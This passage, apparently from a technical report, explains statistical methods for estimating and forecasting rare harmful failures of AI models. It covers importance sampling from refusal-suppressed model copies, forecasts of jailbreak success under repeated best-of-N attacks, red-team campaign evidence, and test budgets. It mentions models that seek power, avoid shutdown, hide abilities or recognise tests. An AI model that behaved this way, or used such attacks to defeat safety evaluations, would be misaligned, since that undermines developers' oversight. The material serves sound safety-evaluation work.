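Once people review every flag, false alarms only take up reviewers' time, so it makes sense to have the grader flag more answers. Suppose a stricter setting raises sensitivity from 80% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. Reviewers would have to read about 300 answers instead of 30, which would take ten hours instead of one, but the bound would fall from 2.4 to 2.0 in 10,000. If reviewers also made mistakes and recognised only 95% of the failures that reached them, the combined sensitivity would be about 90% and the bound 2.1 in 10,000.

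People can also read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to plant, but rare ones require a large sample. If 1,000 such answers contain no failures, the upper bound from the rule of three is still 30 failures in 10,000. Lowering that to 1 in 10,000 would mean reading the whole test. Random sampling is better for finding common failures that the grader misses, since 300 answers would very probably reveal a kind of failure that made up 1% of those passed. Reviewers would probably find more failures by reading the answers that the grader came closest to flagging, but because those answers are not a random sample, finding no failures among them would not give a bound for the rest.

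## Estimating rare failures by sampling where they occur

When failures are rare, nearly all tests in a plain sample find none. If the assistant failed once in 10,000 conversations, 30,000 realistic tests would produce about three failures. Importance sampling finds more failures with the same budget by drawing tests from a source in which failures are common, then correcting the estimate for the change of source.

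### Weighting each draw

Suppose a model gives reply x with probability f(x), but a tester draws replies from another source, which gives x with probability g(x). A reply that the source produces 1,000 times too often should count for a thousandth as much, so each draw gets the weight

w(x) = f(x) / g(x).

With n draws, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if draw i is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The average contribution of a draw is Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × y(x). The g(x) cancels, which leaves Σ f(x) y(x), the true failure rate. This works only if the source can produce every failure that the model can.

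In the ideal case, this method can cut the number of draws needed by a factor of more than 1,000. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the tester wants a standard error of 30% of that rate. Plain sampling takes about 110,000 draws. A source that makes every failure exactly 1,000 times as likely fails 10% of the time and needs only 100 draws for the same 30% error. Each failure has a weight of 0.001, so ten failures in 100 draws give an estimate of 10 × 0.001/100, or 1 in 10,000.

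Real weights are uneven. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is how often the source fails, and χ², which is zero in the ideal case, measures how much the source's mix of failures differs from the model's own.

Suppose instead that the model fails in two ways, each at a rate of 1 in 20,000, and that the source fails in the first way 9.9% of the time and in the second way 0.1% of the time. The source still fails 10% of the time, but the tester needs about 2,800 draws instead of 100. A tester who stops at 100 has a 90% chance of never seeing the second kind of failure. In that case, all the observed failures have the same weight, so the result looks as precise as in the ideal case. But the estimate is typically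 half the true rate. If one failure of the second kind appears, the estimate jumps to more than five times the true rate.

### A less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues, who drew 10,000 replies to each harmful request, also used importance sampling to estimate the same probabilities with fewer draws. They sample from a copy of the model that they have made less safe. Without retraining it, they shift its internal activity as it runs so that it refuses less often. A larger shift produces more harmful replies, but also more replies that the original model would almost never write.

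Small differences between the two models compound quickly because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the original is 5% more likely than the copy to choose each token in a 200-token reply, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Angell and colleagues keep the sampling close to the original in two ways. In mixing, they average the two models' probabilities at every token, so the mixture can write anything the original can. In switching, the copy writes only the beginning of the reply and the original writes the rest, so the later tokens have a ratio of one and don't affect the weight.

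That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the shift, the proportions of the mixture and the point at which to switch. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. They generate replies under many random combinations of settings and pick out the harmful ones. Then they look for the combination that makes those harmful replies most probable, giving more weight to replies that the original model is more likely to write. They can score each combination by recalculating the probabilities of existing replies, without generating new ones. They use 10% of the requests to choose one combination for each model, then apply it to all the requests.

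Across five open models and 313 requests, most estimates from 1,000 weighted draws per request were close to those from 10,000 plain draws. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws overall, and that 500 are enough for rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in two of the models, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

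This reduction is useful, though far smaller than the 1,100-fold reduction in the ideal case. The comparison can't show how well the method works for the rarest failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 plain draws produce only one failure on average, so the benchmark itself is rough. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no failures. If a request's true rate is 1 in 100,000, 10,000 plain draws would include a failure only about 10% of the time, and the estimated rate would then be 1 in 10,000 or more. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check this way.

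Even an accurate estimate applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. To get a failure rate for real use, a developer would also need to know how often users send each version.

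The grader's false alarms become more damaging too. In the ideal case above, a real failure has a weight of 0.001, but a harmless reply has a weight of about 1.1, because the source produces it slightly less often than the model does. One false alarm among 100 draws would therefore raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 100. People should check the flagged replies with the largest weights first.

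### Learning which inputs cause failures

A tester can also change the inputs instead of the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with nine templates for school maths problems, each with blanks for names and numbers that can be filled in about 100,000 ways. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They took a majority vote over several answers to each problem and counted a failure if the vote was wrong or tied.

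The failures were concentrated in a small part of the input space. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the number for cups of water in the ratio was 1, which often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

Kim and colleagues find such values with another version of the cross-entropy method. They first fill the blanks uniformly at random. After each round, they make the values that appeared in failed problems more likely, so after ten rounds the source is concentrated on problems the model is more likely to fail. They also mix in at least 10% uniform draws so that no weight can exceed ten. The table shows some of their results with a 10% mixture. The saving is the number of plain draws needed for an interval of the same width, divided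 by the number of draws the method needed, including those used for learning.

| Model and problem | Answers per vote | Failures per 100,000 (99% interval) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 | 870 ± 22 | 1.06 times |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 16 | 95.3 ± 1.4 | 156.22 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 16 | 2,590 ± 39 | none |
| Qwen, fish | 4 | 150 ± 5 | 3.68 times |
| Qwen, fish | 16 | 61.4 ± 1.5 | 16.41 times |
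| gpt-oss-20b, fish | 16 | 25.4 ± 1.9 | 3.81 times |

The 156-fold saving was for Gemini on the fruit problem, and no other combination of model and template had a saving above about 17-fold. Voting helps because it removes random slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently, which are easier to find. But users usually get a single answer, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without voting. They also picked the best savings from many sample sizes, so a developer who has to choose the sizes in advance would probably save less.

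Kim and colleagues repeated each estimate 100 times and reported only sample sizes for which at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference rate. The lowest rate the paper estimates is about 17 in 100,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 implied by the "five nines" in its title.

### Towards one in a billion

In an earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate much lower rates in tiny models with one, two or four layers. Each rate was how often random inputs would make a model choose one particular token, and the true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true rates with more than four billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

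The best methods searched for inputs that triggered the token and reweighted them. Other methods needed no triggering input, because they fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare output. These did worse, but Wu and Hilton explain that they could still be valuable when a search would fail. For example, a model might compute SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input for a chosen output. The probability of any output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

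On the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that the search methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. It proposes multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a billion could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. Multilevel splitting produced fewer zero estimates, but the errors varied widely from token to token.

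Yang and colleagues have since estimated similar rates in larger models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. They train a temporary copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For some events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The events were appearances of particular tokens, not harmful replies, because the researchers could verify the tokens' true rates.

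The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 draws per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. If the true rate were 1 in 100 million, an estimate within that range could be anywhere from about 1 in 1.6 billion to 1 in 6 million. This might be enough to show a developer that a risk is far below the limit, but not whether a risk near the limit is above or below it.

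### When the source leaves out a kind of failure

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested importance sampling on failures that they could also count directly. They trained Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then made insecure code common again by more than reversing the effect of that training. For short expressions, where a failure takes only one form, the typical reweighted estimate was within a factor of about 1.35 of the direct count. In longer functions, the same flaw can take several forms, and the altered source didn't always produce them all. The table shows six of the twelve rates they estimated for such functions, each from 1,024 draws from the altered source.

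| Directly counted failures per 100,000 | Share of those failures whose code also came from the altered source | Estimate divided by direct count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.008 to 0.02 |
| 10 | 0% | 11 | 0.19 to 52 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.021 to 0.091 |
| 110 | 61% | 4.56 | 0.79 to 13 |
| 9 | 94% | 0.80 | 0.50 to 1.33 |
| 720 | 100% | 0.94 | 0.66 to 1.36 |

In the first row, the estimate is about 1/75 of the direct count, and the narrow interval doesn't reveal the error. A developer who relied on it would think the model failed about once in 600,000 tries when it really failed about once in 8,000. The same problem causes the overestimate in the second row, where one rare failure with a huge weight happened to appear in the sample. The developer can't see the second column without the large direct count that importance sampling is meant to avoid.

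Reichherzer and colleagues prefer to measure how fast the failure rate changes as they exaggerate the reversal, then extend that trend back to the original model. The resulting estimate was 1.31 times the direct count in the first row, but only 0.12 times in the third. For 37 of the 41 rates in the study, the estimate was within a factor of three. This method doesn't require a complete sample of failures, but it does require the trend to stay roughly straight all the way back to the original model.

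The spread of the weights isn't a reliable warning either. The usual check is to keep sampling until the estimated variance is small, but Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this has a high chance of stopping too soon. The number of draws at which this happens depends only on the chosen tolerance, not on how well the source matches the target.

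Testers sometimes cap extreme weights at a fixed maximum, a technique described in *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021). Capping reduces the estimate's variance, but it can only lower the estimated failure rate, which can make an unsafe model look safe enough to release.

Testers can avoid an altered source by sampling from the original model and abandoning unpromising replies early. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to judge which partly written replies seem more likely to end in failure, and regularly move the budget to those. But if those signals miss a kind of failure, the extra budget won't go to it.

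### Who can calculate the weights

A tester who sees only a model's text can't calculate f(x) for a reply. Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues needed the full token probabilities from two versions of the model. Developers have this access to their own models, but independent evaluators often don't.

Kim and colleagues needed neither, because they changed only the inputs. They did need to know how probable each input was, which was easy because they had written the templates themselves. Nobody can say how likely a user is to type one exact message, but a developer can use past conversations to estimate what share concern topics such as medicine or weapons. The developer can then test some topics more heavily and weight the results by those shares.

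### Why zero failures give no simple bound

If 30,000 independent plain tests of the assistant find no failures, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the tests use draws from an altered source instead, the same bound applies to the source's failure rate, not the assistant's. The weighted estimate of the assistant's failure rate is zero, and so is its standard error. This could mean that the assistant is very safe, or that the source doesn't produce the kinds of failure the assistant has.

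Getting a bound for the assistant requires a limit on the weights. If no possible failure has a weight above W, the assistant's failure rate is at most W times the source's, so n clean draws give

p ≤ 3W/n.

To meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 with 30,000 clean draws, W would have to be 0.1, which means the source would have to make every kind of failure at least ten times as likely, including kinds nobody has thought of. Even if the source does produce failures, a guaranteed bound still requires a value for W, because one unseen failure with a very large weight could greatly change the estimate.

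Mixing in the original distribution guarantees a value for W, but that value may be too large to be useful. If a tenth of the draws come from the assistant's real distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and the bound on the failure rate is 10 in 10,000. The 3,000 draws from the real distribution would have given the same bound on their own.

The developer could instead assume that failures occur only in certain conversations. If these make up a tenth of all conversations and all 30,000 tests go to them without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for that tenth and 1 in 100,000 overall, which just meets the limit. But these tests don't measure the failure rate in the other nine tenths. If the developer moved 3,000 of the tests there and still found no failures, the overall bound without the assumption would be 9 in 10,000, much higher than if all the tests had been spread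 evenly.

For a model that never failed in their tests, Kim and colleagues reported with 99% confidence that the failure rate was at most about 0.5 in 100,000. They could use an ordinary formula because their method samples inputs uniformly until it finds a failure. However, the formula assumes a million independent trials, and their trials reused stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so the bound is less certain than it looks.

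Engineers have had the same difficulty with other complex systems. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) shows that the cross-entropy method and splitting can both underestimate a failure rate without warning. It offers a guaranteed upper bound, but the guarantee assumes, roughly, that pushing an input further in the same direction never turns a failure back into a success. That may be reasonable for the load on a bridge, but conversations have no obvious equivalent to increasing the load.

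## Predicting failures under mass use and repeated attack

A test in which the assistant never fails can still contain near misses. If the developer tries each prompt once, a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply will almost certainly pass, and so will one with a 1 in a billion chance, even though the first is 100,000 times as likely to fail. A developer that measures these chances can see how the highest one rises as it tests more prompts, and extend the trend to the far larger number that users will send.

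Jones, Tong and colleagues introduced this method in Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025). They call a prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, the q(x) in the failure-rate formula.

### Extending a line from ten near misses

Suppose the developer takes 30,000 realistic prompts and calculates the probability that the assistant would give one particular harmful reply to each. This takes a single run of the model per prompt, because the model assigns a probability to every token of that reply. The highest of the 30,000 probabilities is 1 in 10,000. The tenth highest is 1 in a million, so about one prompt in 3,000 has a probability at least that high.

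Let Q(n) be the probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. To forecast Q(n) for larger n, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q),

which rises with q. They assume that, among the highest scores, the share S of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. One prompt in n scores above ψ when S is 1/n, so the forecast is

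ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, with Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of Q(n) by the same proportion. In the example, the highest probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. After another tenfold increase, the exponent would be about −2.7. The table continues this trend and also shows the results if the top prompt's probability had been 1 in 100,000 instead.

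| Number of prompts | Highest probability | If the top test prompt had been safer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 140 | 1 in 6,100 |

A single prompt has changed the first-month forecast by a factor of more than 40. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but it still depends heavily on which prompts the developer happened to pick.

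The line is based on extreme value theory. If someone repeatedly draws a large sample of independent values and records the largest value in each, the distribution of those maxima, after rescaling, approaches one of three families under fairly general conditions. In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high value falls exponentially as the value rises, which produces the straight line. The other two families produce curves. The theory doesn't determine which family a model's scores belong to. Jones and colleagues expect Gumbel partly by analogy with training. A model's error falls predictably as training uses more computing power, and searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but only data can show whether it fits.

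### Three forecasts and their errors

The same line gives three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, which is 1 in 140 for the assistant's first million. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 460, it would be one prompt in 300,000. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once:

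1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

The line in the example puts the aggregate risk over the assistant's million conversations at about 4%. That is far more reassuring than the rule of three, which after 30,000 clean tests allows up to 100 failures in the same million conversations. However, this estimate covers only one wording of one harmful reply, and it depends entirely on the line being right.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts about each topic. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with the results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times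 too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst-query risk, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, rising to 86% when the researchers went from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were probably too small for this to matter in practice, since the average error in the probability itself was under two percentage points. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

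The longest forecasts extrapolated by a factor of 1,000, such as from 100 prompts to 100,000. Some forecasts of aggregate risk went from 1,000 prompts to 500,000, although the larger sets reused the same 100,000 prompts. Nobody has checked such a forecast against billions of real conversations.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a key piece of information. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured value. When no test prompt elicited the information more than half the time but some prompt in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases. Using the method with sampled replies takes a lot of testing, since 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts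 would use more than three times the assistant's budget. The method also needs at least ten prompts that produce some failures, so a developer whose tests found no failures can't use it.

The method also worked in a test without attackers. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open conversation.

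### When rare prompts are different

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report a less favourable result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts labelled toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050.

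Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. The first comes from which prompts happen to land in the test. With ten points plotted the usual way, it tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. The second is curvature. The forecast is too low if the highest scores grow faster than a straight line, and too high if they grow more slowly. The third arises when users send a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

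The third part is the most dangerous for a release decision. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 is in a dialect that the assistant's developer never thought of, and the assistant fails in half of those conversations. In the first month there would be about 20 such conversations and ten failures, which is the developer's whole allowance. A test of 30,000 realistic prompts would have a 55% chance of including none in that dialect. If it included none, the fitted line would be the same as if the dialect didn't exist, and the forecast would still be a 4% chance of a single failure. A better formula can't fix this, because the prompts in the test carry no information about the missing ones.

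A change in who uses the assistant has the same effect. If speakers of that dialect became ten times as common after release, the average would rise from 10 failures a month to 100, even though the model hadn't changed. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, so their accuracy figures don't reflect such changes. They suggest recalculating the forecast from real traffic, which would detect some changes, but only after the model is in use.

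Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 60 and 14 in two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a simulated grid with traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. Such training might make a model easier to certify, but a developer would have to know which kinds of failure to include in it.

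Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case on unseen prompts without fitting a line. They first estimate each test prompt's probability of a harmful reply by importance sampling, which covers every harmful wording and not just one sentence. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of test prompts exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. Angell and colleagues put 30% of 7,725 reworded requests in a test set and used them to predict the worst case in the other 70%, with good results. But each request had 25 rewordings, which they split at random, so almost every request had versions in both sets. The experiment shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to predict than new requests. Also, if no test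 prompt exceeds τ, the formula gives a zero chance that any new prompt will, however many new prompts there are.

### An attacker who keeps trying

Ordinary users mostly send a request once, but an attacker can send the same harmful request a thousand times, perhaps with small changes, until one attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over a set of harmful requests gives the attack success rate after N attempts.

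The average depends on how θ varies between requests, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain. They assume that θ follows a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which leads to the same beta-binomial model that describes repeated answers to one prompt. For large N, the success rate is approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

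where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table applies the exact version of this formula to two imaginary attacks that both succeed 10% of the time on the first attempt.

| Attempts | α = 0.1, β = 0.9 | α = 1, β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 53% |
| 100 | 41% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 99% |

In the first column of results, a few requests nearly always succeed and many almost never do, so persistence gains the attacker little. In the second, most requests have a modest chance, and nearly all of them eventually succeed. A larger α therefore means that success grows faster with more attempts. (The paper's discussion of attack budgets gives the opposite interpretation, but its own formula supports this one.)

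Requests with θ near zero determine the long-run trend because they are the ones still unbroken after many attempts. For any single request, the chance of no success shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves the general result that the average of this chance across requests follows a power law in N if and only if the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero.

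To predict success after N attempts, Feng, Liu and colleagues make n attempts on each request, estimate α from the results, and calculate

1 − (1 − success rate after n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

In one experiment, the exponent α was 0.16, and the reported prediction implies that all of the first 100 attempts failed on about 37% of requests. Ten times as many attempts should multiply that share by 10^(−0.16), or 0.69, leaving about 26%. The predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts was 74.3%, and the measured rate was 75.2%.

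The researchers tested 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two graders on 159 harmful requests. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted results for 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline calculates 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ, where θ is a request's observed success rate and N is the number of attempts, so it predicts that a request with no observed successes will never succeed. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but only a 37% chance that 1,000 will.

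Their results also show why a single attempt is a poor way to compare attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changed the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than one that used a trained model to add text. By 15 attempts, the random attack had succeeded on more requests than the other, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75%.

A few months earlier, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) recommended the same statistical model, the beta-binomial, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They did so because fitting a straight line to success rates on a logarithmic scale can fail badly. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the early trend may not last. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1. A line drawn through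 the values at one and ten attempts would predict that 0.5% of requests remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 5%.

The beta model has limits too. It fitted acceptably in nine of Feng, Liu and colleagues' 12 combinations, and its errors were more often underestimates than overestimates. It also implies that every request will eventually succeed. The researchers offer a version in which some requests never succeed, but 100 attempts can't distinguish these from requests with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt. Such a request would fail all 100 attempts 99% of the time.

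Both groups assume that θ stays the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who learn from earlier replies. If an attacker makes 50 attempts with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, then finds an approach with a 10% chance, at least one of the next 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed. A fit to the first 50 would not predict this. Results from Angell and colleagues suggest how much a better approach can help an attacker. In 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests with the original wording, and to 61% with the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings.

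### What a failed campaign proves

An expert red team adapts in the same way, so its whole campaign counts as one trial. For Kaur, a second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

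(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In Kaur's example, where q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, this factor is one ninth. Someone who started from even odds would put the probability that the model is dangerous at 10% after one failed campaign, 1.2% after two and 0.14% after three. The regulator who wanted odds of at most 1 to 100 would need three failed campaigns, instead of the 915 clean trials required with fixed prompts and a failure rate of 1%.

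A high success rate against dangerous models doesn't by itself make a failed campaign informative. If q₀ were 0.85, the regulator would need 12 failed campaigns. If q₀ were also 0.9, no number of failures would be evidence of safety. Any of these cases could apply to a red team that reports breaking 90% of the models it attacks.

Kaur's rates are illustrative, so a developer has to measure its own. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, which is a model known to be dangerous, such as a copy trained to comply with harmful requests. Measuring q₀ requires models that the developer has good reason to consider acceptable, and these are harder to identify. Few laboratories could afford many campaigns against both kinds of model.

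Suppose the assistant's developer runs ten campaigns against each kind of reference model and matches Kaur's example, with nine successes against the dangerous one and one against the acceptable one. The 95% lower bound on q₁ is 61%, and the upper bound on q₀ is 39%. With these bounds, a failed campaign against the assistant would multiply the odds by about 0.65 instead of 0.11. If the developer ran 100 campaigns against each and got the same proportions, the factor would be about 0.2.

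The reference model also has to resemble the assistant in the traits that affect how easily it can be broken. A model trained to comply openly may be much easier to break than one that hides a dangerous ability or recognises tests. The measured q₁ would then be too high, and a failed campaign would seem more reassuring than it is.

Even an accurate q₁ applies only to the methods the red team used. If someone publishes a better attack a month after release, the earlier failed campaigns provide no evidence about whether it works on the assistant. The developer would have to run new campaigns with that attack, on both the reference models and the assistant, before it could say how much evidence another failed campaign provides.

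## Spending a limited test budget

The assistant's developer can afford 30,000 tests. Suppose each one costs 50 cents, which pays for the assistant's replies, a language model that plays the user and another that grades the result. The budget is then $15,000, but showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 299,572 tests with no failures and cost about $150,000. If the assistant were an agent that worked through long tasks at $20 each, those 299,572 tests would cost about $6 million. The $15,000 would pay for only 750 of these agent tests, and even if none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 250.

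### What a test costs

Both prices are invented, but published tests cost similar amounts. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, an average of $1.84 each. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, or $475 per paper.

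Running every task on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost to about $320,000. Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service test, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when a task counts only if the agent succeeds on all eight runs.

The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the cost of testing. On a test of web browsing, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. A developer can save money by testing with cheaper software, but only if its users will get the same software.

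Waiting for prices to fall could make a test much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If the cost of the assistant's test fell at that rate, the $150,000 test would cost about $11,500 a year later.

But a developer has to test its newest model, which is often larger than the last one and reasons for longer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that a given level of performance became five to ten times cheaper each year, yet the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices across the whole market fell much more slowly, by about half in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning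 models used more tokens.

Cheaper models can still save money on the parts of a test that don't need the newest model. If grading accounts for 20 of the 50 cents and an older grader is good enough, a 13-fold fall in its price would cut the cost of a test to about 32 cents.

### More runs or longer runs

Tests of agents usually have a token budget, a limit on how much text the model can process or generate on one task. With a fixed amount of money, a larger token budget means fewer runs.

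The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of the token budget in *More compute, more capability*. About 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which here means how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the estimate rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

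A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Twelve runs of 2.5 million tokens would have used the same total as one run of 30 million, but all twelve would have failed.

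The table shows three ways to spend a billion tokens testing whether an agent can do something dangerous. The bound applies only to successes the agent could achieve within the token budget.

| Tokens per run | Number of runs | Upper bound on the success rate if every run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 400 | 0.7% |
| 10 million | 100 | 3.0% |
| 50 million | 20 | 13.9% |

The 400 short runs give the tightest bound, but they provide no evidence about an attack that takes 30 million tokens. The 20 long runs could reveal such an attack, though they would probably miss it if it worked only 1% of the time.

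It makes sense to start with a few long runs, see whether the model keeps solving more of the harder tasks as the budget grows, and then choose a length for the remaining runs. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results at a range of budgets, and cautions that an apparent plateau in performance may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of steps.

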